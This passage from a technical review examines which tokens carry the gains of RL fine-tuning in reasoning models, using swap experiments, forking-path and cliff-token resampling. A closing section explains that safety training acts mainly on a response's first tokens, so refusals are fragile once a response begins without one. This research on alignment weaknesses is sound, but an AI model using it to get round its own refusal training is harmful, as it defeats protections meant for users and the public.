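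The researchers also limited the number of swaps. After the last permitted swap, the main model finishes the response alone, even where the two models disagree strongly. With a limit of ten swaps in the forward direction, any gain has to come from how those ten tokens affect what the base model writes next.

A swap changes the text only if the second model's token differs from the one the main model would have drawn. With SimpleRL on AIME 2024, the RL model drew about 75 tokens per response, but only 38 of them differed from the base model's. The table shows how many swaps were needed to roughly match the second model's accuracy, counting only those that changed the token.

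| Benchmark and RL model | Tokens inserted | Number per response | Share of response (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | RL into base | 38 | 3.9 | 8.2 | above 25 |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | base into RL | 29 | 5.0 | 25.5 | below 8.3 |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | RL into base | 280 | 7.8 | 8.2 | above 44 |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | base into RL | 173 | 10.1 | 44.8 | below 8.5 |
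| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | RL into base | 13 | 1.5 | 5.3 | above 14 |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | base into RL | 31 | 4.7 | 12.7 | below 4 |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | RL into base | 230 | 6.5 | 5.0 | above 33 |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | base into RL | 181 | 9.9 | 32.0 | below 4.5 |

DAPO improved the base model more than SimpleRL did, and transferring or removing its improvement takes more swaps. The number of swaps depends partly on tuning, because the researchers set a separate threshold for each combination of model, benchmark and direction.

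Swapping tokens at random positions raised accuracy much more slowly. This control is weaker than it seems, because the two models would write the same token at most positions, so most random swaps change nothing.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues reached a similar result with a rule that needs no threshold. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), they used the RL model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. On 120 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0%, its GRPO-trained version 19.3% and the combination 18.4%. The combination took 4% of its tokens from the RL model and recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). Those tokens also changed the rest of the response. The base model alone averaged 3,248 tokens per response and the combination 6,217, almost as many as the RL model's 6,504.

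### Many small choices

In *Sparse but Critical*, accuracy rises smoothly with the limit on swaps in the forward direction and falls smoothly in the reverse direction. Each changed token adds a little under half a percentage point on average for SimpleRL and about an eighth of a point for DAPO. The gain is therefore spread over many token choices in the response.

A smooth average can hide abrupt changes in single responses. Suppose one swap decides the outcome of each response, but it is the third swap in one and the thirtieth in another. The average over hundreds of responses would rise just as steadily, so we can't tell from the curve how many tokens matter in any one response.

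Results for individual problems are less regular. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* reports that accuracy generally rose with more swaps and then fluctuated, though on some problems it stayed at zero throughout. On a few problems, a small number of swaps lowered accuracy before further swaps raised it. After examining these cases, the researchers suggest that the first RL tokens led into text that the base model could not continue coherently.

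Some altered tokens also affect the score more than others. Every response from Zhang and colleagues' combined system began with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening. When they forced the base model to begin with that word and gave it no other help, its score rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from training. The 35% figure is rough because the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across repeated runs.

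The later swaps added another 5.2 points, most of which came from the RL model's specific tokens. When the researchers kept the "Alright" opening but used the base model's most likely token at the later positions, the score reached only 14.7%.

### Which rule finds the right tokens?

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates* compares several criteria for replacing a base model's tokens with an RL model's. The base model draws each token, and the RL model draws a replacement if the criterion is met. One criterion is high entropy in the base model, and another is high KL divergence between the two models. A third is that the signed log-probability change of the base model's token is below a negative threshold, meaning that training made the token much less likely.

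The researchers tested the rules on AIME 2024 with three pairs of models. All the rules matched the RL model's accuracy after replacing between 5% and 30% of tokens. The signed rule needed the fewest replacements, followed by divergence and then entropy, and random replacement was far worse. With the signed rule, replacing 8.8% of tokens raised the base model's accuracy to 52.0%, against 52.6% for the DAPO model. For Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with PPO, replacing 10.8% matched its accuracy of 46.2%. For the 14-billion-parameter GRPO model of Huan and colleagues, replacing 5.4% gave 53.7%, against the RL model's 54.6%.

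At a replacement rate of about 8%, the entropy rule mostly introduced connecting words such as "thus", while the other two rules introduced more mathematical symbols.

### Why the sign matters

Entropy and divergence depend only on the position, but the signed change also depends on which token the model drew there. Suppose the base model gives "so" a probability of 60% and "but" 40%, and training swaps the two. The entropy stays the same after training, and the divergence is the same whichever word the model draws. The signed change is −0.41 for "so" and +0.41 for "but".

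A rule with a threshold of −0.3 replaces only "so", the word that training discouraged. A divergence rule that selects this position replaces whichever word the base model drew. If that word was "but", the RL model draws "so" instead 40% of the time.

The signed rule may need fewer swaps partly because it pushes the text further in the trained direction than training did, which is separate from whether it finds better positions. It keeps every "but" and redraws every "so", which makes the final chance of "but" 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 76%. The RL model and the divergence rule both produce "but" 60% of the time.

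The counting method may also favour the signed rule. A divergence rule often replaces a token with the same token, so its replacement rate can overstate how much text it changes. In *Sparse but Critical*, the RL model drew 11.9% of tokens to match DAPO on AIME 2024, but only 7.8% differed from the base model's. That is close to the signed rule's 8.8% for a DAPO model with the same base, although the two studies used different limits on response length.

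If the signed change marks what improves the answers, moving slightly further in the same direction might improve them again. The researchers tried this at the positions that the signed rule selected, drawing from

$$\pi_\gamma(v) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(v)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

with $\gamma$ at 0.05 or 0.1. In the example above, a $\gamma$ of 0.1 raises the probability of "but" from 60% to 62%. The best setting for each model beat the RL model by between 1 and 3 points. But the researchers tried ten settings per model, and only for DAPO did most of them help. Nine of its ten settings beat the RL model, compared with four for Open-Reasoner-Zero and five for the GRPO model.

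### How much of the recovery follows from the method?

The swap rules based on divergence or signed change require running the RL model at every position, which makes some of the recovery almost automatic. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case. It had both models always choose their most likely token, and used the RL model's choice wherever the two differed. This combination matched the RL model's accuracy exactly on all four pairs of models.

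This result was almost guaranteed, because replacing the base model's token with the RL model's wherever their choices differ produces the RL model's own response. The experiment does show that only 1% to 4% of tokens have to change.

Random sampling loosens this guarantee but doesn't remove it. *Sparse but Critical* proves a bound for a rule that swaps wherever the KL divergence exceeds $\varepsilon$:

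$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{mix}} \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{RL}}) \le \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

Here $P_{\mathrm{mix}}$ and $P_{\mathrm{RL}}$ are the probabilities that the combined system and the RL model assign to whole responses, and $N_0$ is the number of positions without a swap. If the models differ by at most 0.001 nats at each of 960 such positions, the combined system is within about 1 nat of the RL model over the whole response. Recovering the RL model's accuracy then shows little more than that the two models rarely differ.

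The runs with a limited number of swaps are better evidence, because the base model writes everything after the last swap. Given 256 attempts, the combination that Zhang and colleagues tested solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, against 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the RL model has a confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points. The changes that the swaps leave out seem to reduce the variety of the RL model's solutions while adding little to its accuracy.

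Akgül and colleagues also ran a version that chose positions using only the base model's entropy. Wherever it exceeded 1.2 nats, they inserted the RL model's top token. The text could differ from the RL model's response only where the base model was fairly sure of the next token and training had changed its top choice. Accuracy matched the RL model's on one pair, came close on another and beat the base model's on the other two. For the first pair at least, the changes training made where the base model was confident did not affect the score.

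This result favours entropy more than the ranking on AIME 2024 did, but it comes from the easier MATH-500 benchmark, with one response per problem from each model. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's entropy ranked the 10% of positions with the largest KL divergence above other positions about 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the 10% of tokens with the lowest signed change, the best single measure from the base model reached 63%. They consider this second target noisy, but the base model's uncertainty still seems to be a good guide to where training changed the distribution and a poor guide to which of the base model's choices training discouraged.

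Akgül and colleagues ran a training experiment that did not use an RL model. They trained the base model on its own responses to 50 problems that it sometimes solved. At uncertain positions, the method made tokens from correct responses more likely and tokens from wrong ones less likely. At all other positions, a KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. They describe the method as avoiding reinforcement learning, although it closely resembles a single round of GRPO with an entropy mask.

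Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two public RL models trained from the same base scored 41.0% and 48.5%. This suggests that changes at uncertain positions can be enough to improve answers. The evidence is stronger than that from an ordinary entropy mask because the penalty discourages changes at other positions. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format.

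### Whose ability do the swapped tokens carry?

A swapped token can also add ability that the base model would never have acquired from training. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B-Base write answers, but Qwen3-8B, a separate reasoning model more than ten times its size, took over where the two models strongly disagreed. With about 13% of tokens from the larger model, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.0% to 52.4%, compared with 43.4% for the reasoning version of the smaller model.

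The choice of position mattered here as well. Letting the larger model choose the tokens at a random quarter of positions gave 26.4%, and letting it choose the same number of tokens at the start of the response gave 25.7%. Letting it choose only at the 4% of positions where the models disagreed most gave 29.1%.

The borrowed ability is a smaller problem when the second model is the RL-trained version of the first, since training is then the only difference between them. But each token the trained model supplies still depends on its processing of all the preceding text. It may evaluate a thousand positions to find the 38 that need changing and choose the new tokens. Swap experiments therefore support the claim that a few tokens in the text account for the gain, but they don't show that training made a small or simple change to the model.

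### Tokens that look interchangeable

Many swaps seem trivial to a reader. *Sparse but Critical* describes the base-model tokens that ruined the RL model's responses as mostly plausible and reasonable in meaning. Zhang and colleagues classified the swaps in 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About 240 swaps per response changed the text. Of these, three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, 12% moved text into or out of mathematical notation, and 2% were openings and pauses such as "Alright" and "Wait".

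One response shows how a small word can matter. The problem asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The expression factors to give two families of solutions, one with 51 pairs and the other with 67. After adding these to get 118, the base model would have started a new section, but the RL model chose "Wait", and the text continued with a question about whether the families overlap. The base model then wrote most of the check, found that (0, 0) belongs to both families and gave the correct answer of 117. It reached 117 in 10 of 16 attempts with the RL model's tokens swapped in, and in none of 16 without them.

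Inserting "Wait" by rule lowered the base model's AIME score. Forcing the word whenever the model began a new section after a formula reduced the score from 10.0% to 4.5%. Forcing it whenever it was among the model's top five candidates for the next token reduced the score to 6.3%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. The RL model writes "Wait" nearly six times per response and still scores higher, so the benefit depends on where the word appears.

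That leaves two explanations for the trivial-looking swaps. Replacing "perhaps" with "maybe" could change later text in a way no reader would predict, or it could have no effect and be included only because the rule counts every disagreement. Researchers could distinguish between these by undoing one swap at a time and resampling the rest of the response. Until they do, we should treat the swap counts as upper limits on how many tokens matter.

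### Beyond Qwen and mathematics

The basic result holds in a few models from other families. Cross-sampling worked in both directions on Mistral-Small-24B. Zhang and colleagues raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on MATH-500 from 46.2% to 57.5%, an increase equal to 86.5% of the gain from its training. The ranking of swap rules has much narrower support, since it comes from three Qwen models and the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Signed change may not be the best swap rule for other models, even if their gains also depend on few tokens.

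The restriction to mathematics matters more. Each problem has one checkable answer, and a long solution gives a model many chances to correct a mistake. Shen and colleagues report some initial evidence from science questions on GPQA-Diamond, but list programming and work by agents among the areas still to test. An agent that deletes the wrong file may be unable to undo the error later, so the number of tokens that matter and where they occur in the response could both be quite different.

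## Are uncertain tokens the points where the outcome is decided?

The few direct measurements suggest that uncertain tokens usually don't decide the outcome. At 301 of 500 highly uncertain positions, the choice among plausible next tokens changed the success rate by less than 8 percentage points. Some tokens decide the answer, but entropy alone doesn't identify them.

### Uncertainty about the word and about the result

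How much a position matters depends on what follows each token the model might write there. Let $p_v$ be the probability of token $v$ and $Q_v$ the chance of a correct answer after writing it. Before the draw, the chance of success is $V = \sum_v p_v Q_v$, and the draw shifts it by an average of

$$D = \sum_v p_v\,|Q_v - V|$$

Entropy takes no account of $Q_v$. The table compares it with the average shift at four invented positions, each with two candidate tokens.

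| Position | Token probabilities (%) | Success after each (%) | Entropy (nats) | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" or "thus" | 50, 50 | 60, 60 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Good or poor method | 50, 50 | 90, 30 | 0.69 | 30 |
| Sound step or rare slip | 99, 1 | 90, 0 | 0.06 | 1.8 |
| Confident error or rare correction | 99, 1 | 0, 90 | 0.06 | 1.8 |

At the two confident positions, sampling a rare token shifts the chance of success by 89 percentage points, although the average shift is small. Researchers look for turning points, where the distribution of outcomes shifts sharply, by generating continuations and checking their outcomes.

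### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a way to do this and applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5:

1. The model writes one response, called the base path, and the researchers record the probabilities of the leading candidates at each position.
2. At every position, they take each candidate with a probability of at least 5%, append it to the text so far and have the model write 30 continuations.
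3. A second language model extracts the final answer from each continuation.
4. The researchers combine the answers into an outcome distribution for the position, weighting each candidate by its probability.
5. They fit a statistical model that looks for abrupt changes in this distribution along the response.

In symbols, the outcome distribution at position $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

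where $x_{<t}$ is the base path up to that position and $o_{t,w}$ gives the share of continuations that reach each answer after token $w$. If the only outcomes are "correct" and "wrong", the share of correct answers is the expected reward $V_t$, and its change from one position to the next is the ideal credit for the token in between.

The last step reduces each distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the response. The statistical model then divides the curve of these distances into segments, each with its own level and slope. It detects a turning point when the evidence for at least one break is more than nine times the evidence for none. Bigelow and colleagues call these points "forking tokens". Wang and colleagues later used the same name for the most uncertain fifth of tokens, which may not affect the answer.

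The researchers analysed about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They found a turning point in none of the responses to a simple coin-flip puzzle and in 7% of short stories. The shares were 27% and 30% on two sets of mathematics problems, 32% and 43% on two sets of factual questions, and 63% on a task of joining the last letters of names.

Some turning points were at words that obviously matter. One question required identifying an actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the model wrote "Mia", after which the continuations settled on Mia Sara. In a physics problem, the outcome depended on whether the first digit of the answer was 9 (54% probability) or 8 (29%). The entropy at that digit was at least 0.99 nats, so both the digit and the result were uncertain. Other turning points were harder to anticipate. In a problem about electricity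 use, the most common final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by".

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how likely a response is to avoid every alternative token that would greatly change the outcome. On a question with two possible answers, "greatly" means by at least 42 points. The average chance ranged from 13% to 33% across the tasks. If each of 150 positions has a 1% chance of producing such a token, the chance of avoiding them all is only 22%. A response can therefore contain no turning point and still have passed many alternative tokens that would have led to a different outcome.

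Because of the 5% cutoff, this method can't detect rare slips. At a position where one token has 99% probability, the method follows only that token. It also generates about a million tokens per response, which would be a serious obstacle to monitoring agents this way.

### How much of the sensitivity is noise?

With 30 continuations, an estimated share of 50% has a standard error of 9 points, so the outcome curve fluctuates even if the tokens have no effect. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with far more samples, using 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models. They resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes longer reasoning, at every sentence. With 200 continuations per candidate, the data totaled 1.77 billion tokens.

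With hundreds of samples, the curves became smooth. They stayed level or drifted slowly, except for sharp changes at a few points. Much of the apparent sensitivity to individual tokens was therefore sampling noise.

The error also shrank at close to the rate expected for independent samples, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of continuations. That rate gives a slope of −0.5 on a logarithmic plot. The measured slope was −0.49 on two questions with 1,000 continuations per candidate and about −0.48 for each model on the full set. This confirms that the samples behaved like independent draws, but the error would shrink at the same rate if the underlying curve were jagged. The evidence for smoothness is the shape of the curves, and the clearest curves, those with 1,000 continuations, cover only two questions.

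The result makes a single comparison between two tokens less reliable when each has only 30 continuations. It doesn't invalidate the turning points found in 2024, because the statistical model detects shifts that last, whereas noise at one position usually disappears at the next.

Smooth curves can also reduce the number of continuations the analysis needs. *Forking Fast* introduces a method that locates the turning points and then averages neighbouring positions between them. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, the method was as accurate as 3.3 times as many continuations without averaging. Wider spacing missed the turning points, and the error near them more than doubled when the interval grew from 4 tokens to 16. Averaging gave no benefit at the largest turning points. Continuations were limited to 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek, so the curves may look different for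 long reasoning or open-ended tasks.

Resampling may also introduce error because it assumes that feeding a model the first part of a response restores the state it was in when it wrote that part. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out that earlier studies of token credit did not compare re-feeding with resuming the original state or measure how much variation the replay itself adds.

### Tokens that lose the answer

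Other researchers track only the chance of a correct answer. The technical report on Microsoft's Phi-4 model (2024) repeatedly divides a response into smaller parts to find "pivotal tokens", where this chance changes by at least 20 percentage points. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2025) looks for the token at which the chance reaches zero and then stays below 5%. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resamples whole sentences, which takes less compute but can't identify the token responsible. It found that a few sentences have a large effect on the outcome and many others have little.

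By the time the chance of success is zero, an earlier token may have done most of the damage. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for that earlier token. They generated 64 continuations after every token in responses from seven models to 230 mathematics problems. They call a token a cliff if the estimated chance of success falls by more than

$$0.1 + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}_t$$

where $\mathrm{SE}_t$ is the standard error of the estimated drop. In practice a drop has to be at least 18 points to count. In 1,610 responses, they found 709 cliffs.

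When Llama-3.1-8B was factoring 1,092, it wrote a second 7 where the correct factor was 3, and most continuations from there were wrong. But a cliff, where the chance of success drops sharply, need not be the mistake itself. In a response by Qwen3-4B, the chance of success fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another, and neither token was the arithmetic error. The chance recovered to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its work. Of the responses with at least one cliff, 32% still reached the right answer.

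Ko and colleagues tested whether cliffs matter by generating new continuations of wrong responses from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on school-level problems, 60% of continuations from before the cliff were correct, compared with 23% from after it.

### Can a confident token lose the answer?

Ko and colleagues also sorted the cliffs by entropy. They call a cliff deterministic if the model wrote its most probable token and the entropy was below 0.056 nats, which means the token had a probability above 99%. Deterministic cliffs made up 48% of cliffs in Qwen3-8B and 22% in Llama-3.1-8B. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the model often goes wrong at tokens it was nearly certain to write, and that an entropy mask would miss these tokens.

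An identity that Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* makes this reading impossible. If a token has probability $p$ and success rate $Q$, and the alternatives have an average success rate of $Q_{\text{alt}}$, then the drop from writing it is

$$V - Q = (1-p)\,(Q_{\text{alt}} - Q)$$

The chance of success before the token already reflects that the model will almost certainly write it. A token with a probability above 99% can therefore lower that chance by less than 1 point, far less than the 18 points needed for a cliff.

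Sampling noise is the likely explanation. Even if the chance of success stays near 50% and no token has any effect, two estimates from 64 continuations each will differ enough to count as a cliff about three times per thousand tokens. The measurements covered every token in responses that often were hundreds of tokens long, so false cliffs could be common.

The new continuations suggest the same conclusion. The table compares the share of deterministic cliffs in each model with the average drop in success at the first cliff, measured using the new continuations.

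| Model | Deterministic share of cliffs (%) | Drop on GSM1K (points) | Drop on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 15 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2 | 18 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4 | 2 | 15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8 | 25 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 37 | 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8 | 27 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0 | 32 | 20 |

Models with more deterministic cliffs tend to show smaller drops when tested again, as they would if many of those cliffs were false. The first three rows cover only 4 to 14 responses per benchmark, so the individual figures are rough. In another test, comparing success rates at every fourth token instead of every token found only 41% of the cliffs. Ko and colleagues attribute much of this to genuine recoveries within a few tokens, but the smooth curves in *Forking Fast* make noise a more likely explanation.

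One kind of confident error is a slip, in which the model samples an unlikely token despite being nearly certain of a better one. A single slip can ruin an answer. Only six of the 709 cliffs were slips like this, partly because most of the models' sampling settings suppress unlikely tokens.

In the other kind, the model is almost certain of a wrong token, so the chance of success is already low and the outcome curve doesn't drop there. If a model always makes the same mistake in a certain type of algebra, the curve falls when the model chooses an approach that needs that algebra, or is low from the beginning. A map of turning points therefore doesn't show every position where a change would improve the answer.

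The remaining cliffs suggest that losses tend to occur where the model has some uncertainty, especially when it doesn't sample its top choice. Such tokens were 5% of all tokens but 53% of cliffs in Llama-3.1-8B, and 3% of tokens but 18% of cliffs in Qwen3-8B. However, the entropy cutoff here is 0.056 nats, far below the 0.672 nats where Wang and colleagues' top fifth of tokens begins, so many of these cliffs could fall outside an entropy mask.

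### Which words are uncertain?

The idea that uncertain tokens are decisions comes in large part from lists of the words involved, and these lists differ. Wang and colleagues found the highest average entropy in words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose". Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, examined text that Qwen3-14B-Base generated at the first step of GRPO training. The 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly functional or formatting tokens, such as "sqrt", "times" and line breaks. The 1% with the lowest probability prominently included "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", along with stray line breaks and other noise.

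Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers made the lists. Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy for each word, while Huang and colleagues counted the tokens in an extreme group, which favors common tokens. For example, a text might contain 10,000 line breaks, 5% of them at highly uncertain positions, and 100 uses of "suppose", 60% of them at such positions. Counting would put line breaks ahead, 500 to 60, although "suppose" is twelve times as likely to be at a highly uncertain position.

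The model probably matters too. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) also counted tokens in text from three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, 45.9 million in total. The fifth of these tokens that contributed most to the average entropy were mainly transition words, in line with Wang and colleagues' results. Those models and the one Wang and colleagues examined had already learned to reason at length, whereas Huang and colleagues used a base model.

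Huang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning gradually eliminates useful but unlikely words by penalising them in wrong responses. Their method, Lp-Reg, adds a KL penalty that protects the least likely 1% of sampled tokens in those responses, unless a token's probability is below 2% of the top candidate's. With one update per batch, Qwen3-14B-Base trained with Lp-Reg averaged 60.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.4% for GRPO and 57.5% for the entropy mask. Applying the same penalty to the most uncertain 1% of tokens brought no improvement.

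These runs also independently test the entropy mask on the 14-billion-parameter base model, where Wang and colleagues reported an average gain of three points. With eight updates per batch, the mask scored 55.9%, slightly below the 56.2% for GRPO with DAPO's looser clipping limit. Each figure is the best score reached during training, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate more.

None of the word lists shows that the words change the answer. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, forcing a base model to write "wait" more often lowered its score, even though the word looks to a reader like a change of direction.

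### Measuring what uncertain choices do

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, directly compared alternative tokens at the same position. They used 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts. In one response to each problem, they picked a position at random, almost always from the most uncertain 5%. About five tokens per position had a probability of at least 1%, and they generated 128 continuations from each.

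On average, the best token had a success rate 7.3 percentage points higher than the worst. The gap exceeded 14.1 points at only a tenth of positions. These figures are too high, because choosing the best and worst of several noisy estimates exaggerates the difference. If five tokens all had an 80% chance of success, estimating each rate from 128 continuations would still produce an average gap of about 8 points.

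Some of the differences in success rate between tokens are real. Yang and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations in which all the tokens at a position had the same chance of success, and every simulation produced less variation than the actual data. But the true average gap is probably well below 7.3 points.

The model's probabilities barely predicted which token was better. Ranking pairs of tokens by probability scored 50.9% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A simple predictor based on the model's internal activations scored 58.7%, and the researchers used a similar one to choose tokens at up to 64 uncertain positions per response. This raised accuracy from 50.2% with ordinary sampling to 54.5%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.6 to 8.3 points. Always taking the most likely token at those positions gave 50.6%, and choosing at random among the plausible ones gave 51.8%. Neither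 result was clearly different from ordinary sampling. Changing how dozens of uncertain tokens were chosen therefore had little net effect on accuracy unless the method favoured better tokens.

In a rough comparison, the best token beat the average candidate by 2.8 points at positions between the 85th and 95th percentiles of entropy, and by 3.6 points at the most uncertain 5% of positions. The first group had fewer candidates per position, about three instead of five, so noise inflated its best score less. The real difference between the groups could therefore be smaller than 0.8 points.

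Cheng and colleagues found that the effect doesn't simply increase with entropy. They generated 256 continuations with and without each sampled token and estimated its value as

$$\Delta = \frac{Q - V}{1-p}$$

The advantage of writing a token over writing one of its alternatives was higher on average for tokens that a GRPO step made more likely than for tokens it made less likely. The gap was largest among the most uncertain 40% of tokens. Restricting the comparison to fewer, more uncertain tokens made the gap smaller, and so did including more confident ones.

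The exact location of that peak is doubtful, because dividing by $1-p$ multiplies the sampling error by 100 for a token with 99% probability. The comparison also covers only averages across tokens. Neither study reports a correlation between a token's entropy and the size of its effect on the answer, so the link is still mostly an assumption for individual tokens.

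## Where in a response does safety training act?

Safety training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones. In chat models that answer immediately, most of the change that produces a refusal is in the first few tokens. Models that reason before answering vary more. In some, the opening sentence determines whether the model refuses, while in others the outcome emerges gradually.

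Much of the evidence mixes training methods. Developers usually start with SFT on examples of good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. DPO uses a fixed dataset, so it doesn't sample from the model during training.

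### Few tokens shift, and mostly early

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared pretrained models with their chat versions by checking how the pretrained model ranked each token the chat version wrote. Over 1,000 prompts, Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the token the pretrained model ranked first at 77.7% of positions and one of its top three at 92.2%. *The Imitation Game*, which later made the same check for mathematics, found a similar share of first-ranked tokens for SFT and a much higher share for reinforcement learning.

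Tokens ranked fourth or lower made up roughly 5% to 8% of the text in three pairs of models. One chat model was trained with SFT and RLHF, and the other two with SFT only. These shifted tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", along with words from refusals and disclaimers, such as "cannot" and "sorry".

The KL divergence between the two models also fell along the response. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's tokens ranked on average within the pretrained model's top five. Some of this decline may occur because the pretrained model is conditioned on the earlier part of the response, which may also partly explain why RLVR's changes are concentrated near the start.

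Lin and colleagues take the result as evidence that alignment is largely superficial. They also found that strong pretrained models, given a system prompt and three example answers but no further training, could match or beat chat versions on their tests. But stylistic tokens can also affect what a model does. The word "sorry", for example, carries no knowledge but can determine whether the model helps with a dangerous request.

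### The first words of a refusal

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied refusals using 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B's chat version began 96.7% with "I am unable".

They then gave such an opening to the pretrained models, which had no safety training, and let them write the rest. The share of harmful responses from Llama-2-7B fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the opening. For Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The pretrained models could already continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making them start one.

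To find where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the chat and pretrained versions on harmful answers written by a different model. The divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later. Because the answers contained no refusal that the pretrained model could have continued, the low divergence later means that training did little to make the chat model switch to refusing partway through. Its refusals are therefore fragile if a response starts without one.

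Qi and colleagues suggest a separate reason for each training method. In SFT, people who write example refusals don't first write half of a harmful answer. In RLHF, the model trains on its own responses, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely samples anything else to learn from. With GRPO, for example, a model that refuses a request 99% of the time has an 85% chance of refusing in all 16 sampled responses. If all 16 responses receive the same reward, every advantage is zero.

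### Why later positions receive little gradient: SFT and DPO

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from the tendency of a language model to continue in the direction its text has already taken. They assume that, for every prompt $x$ and response $y$ in the safety data and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ after which

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon$$

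In other words, after enough of a refusal or a harmful answer, the pretrained model is almost certain of every later token. The argument then has four steps:

1. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes to the logits barely change the distribution. The matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits has a norm below $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.
2. If a change in the weights can affect the logits only by a bounded amount $C$, the gradient of the probabilities with respect to the weights is below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.
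3. The SFT and DPO gradients are sums of terms that contain this factor, so positions after $t_c$ contribute little.
4. A small update leaves the model almost as confident at those positions, so the argument applies again at the next step.

The resulting theorem shows that later distributions stay close to those of the pretrained model throughout training, provided the learning rate shrinks as the number of steps grows. This condition limits how far the weights can move in total. Lyu and colleagues also assume rather than prove that the opening changes enough to produce refusals.

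The larger problem is the near-certainty assumption. On 256 pairs of refusals and harmful answers, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues say this supports a softer version of the assumption. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, however, the first step only limits the norm of that matrix to 1, and the norm never exceeds 0.5 for any distribution, so the bound adds no information.

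The softmax formula gives a better estimate of the effect's size. In SFT, the absolute values of a token's gradient over the logits sum to $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If the pretrained model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.01, the sum is 1.98. If later tokens have an average probability of 0.5, their sums average 1.0. That is about half as much per token, but a refusal has many more later tokens than opening ones, so the later tokens together could still supply most of the gradient. Their updates may largely cancel out if they concern differences in wording.

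In an earlier paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) attribute the pattern to the order of generation. They argue that early tokens influence every later prediction, so training on later predictions also strengthens the signal for early positions, while later tokens receive a weaker one. They don't prove this, and the decline they measured fits the other accounts equally well. On Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence fell from about 1.8 early in the response to about 0.5 later. Even the later value is above the average that Huan and colleagues measured for SFT on mathematics, so later positions did change, and "shallow" means only that they changed less than early ones.

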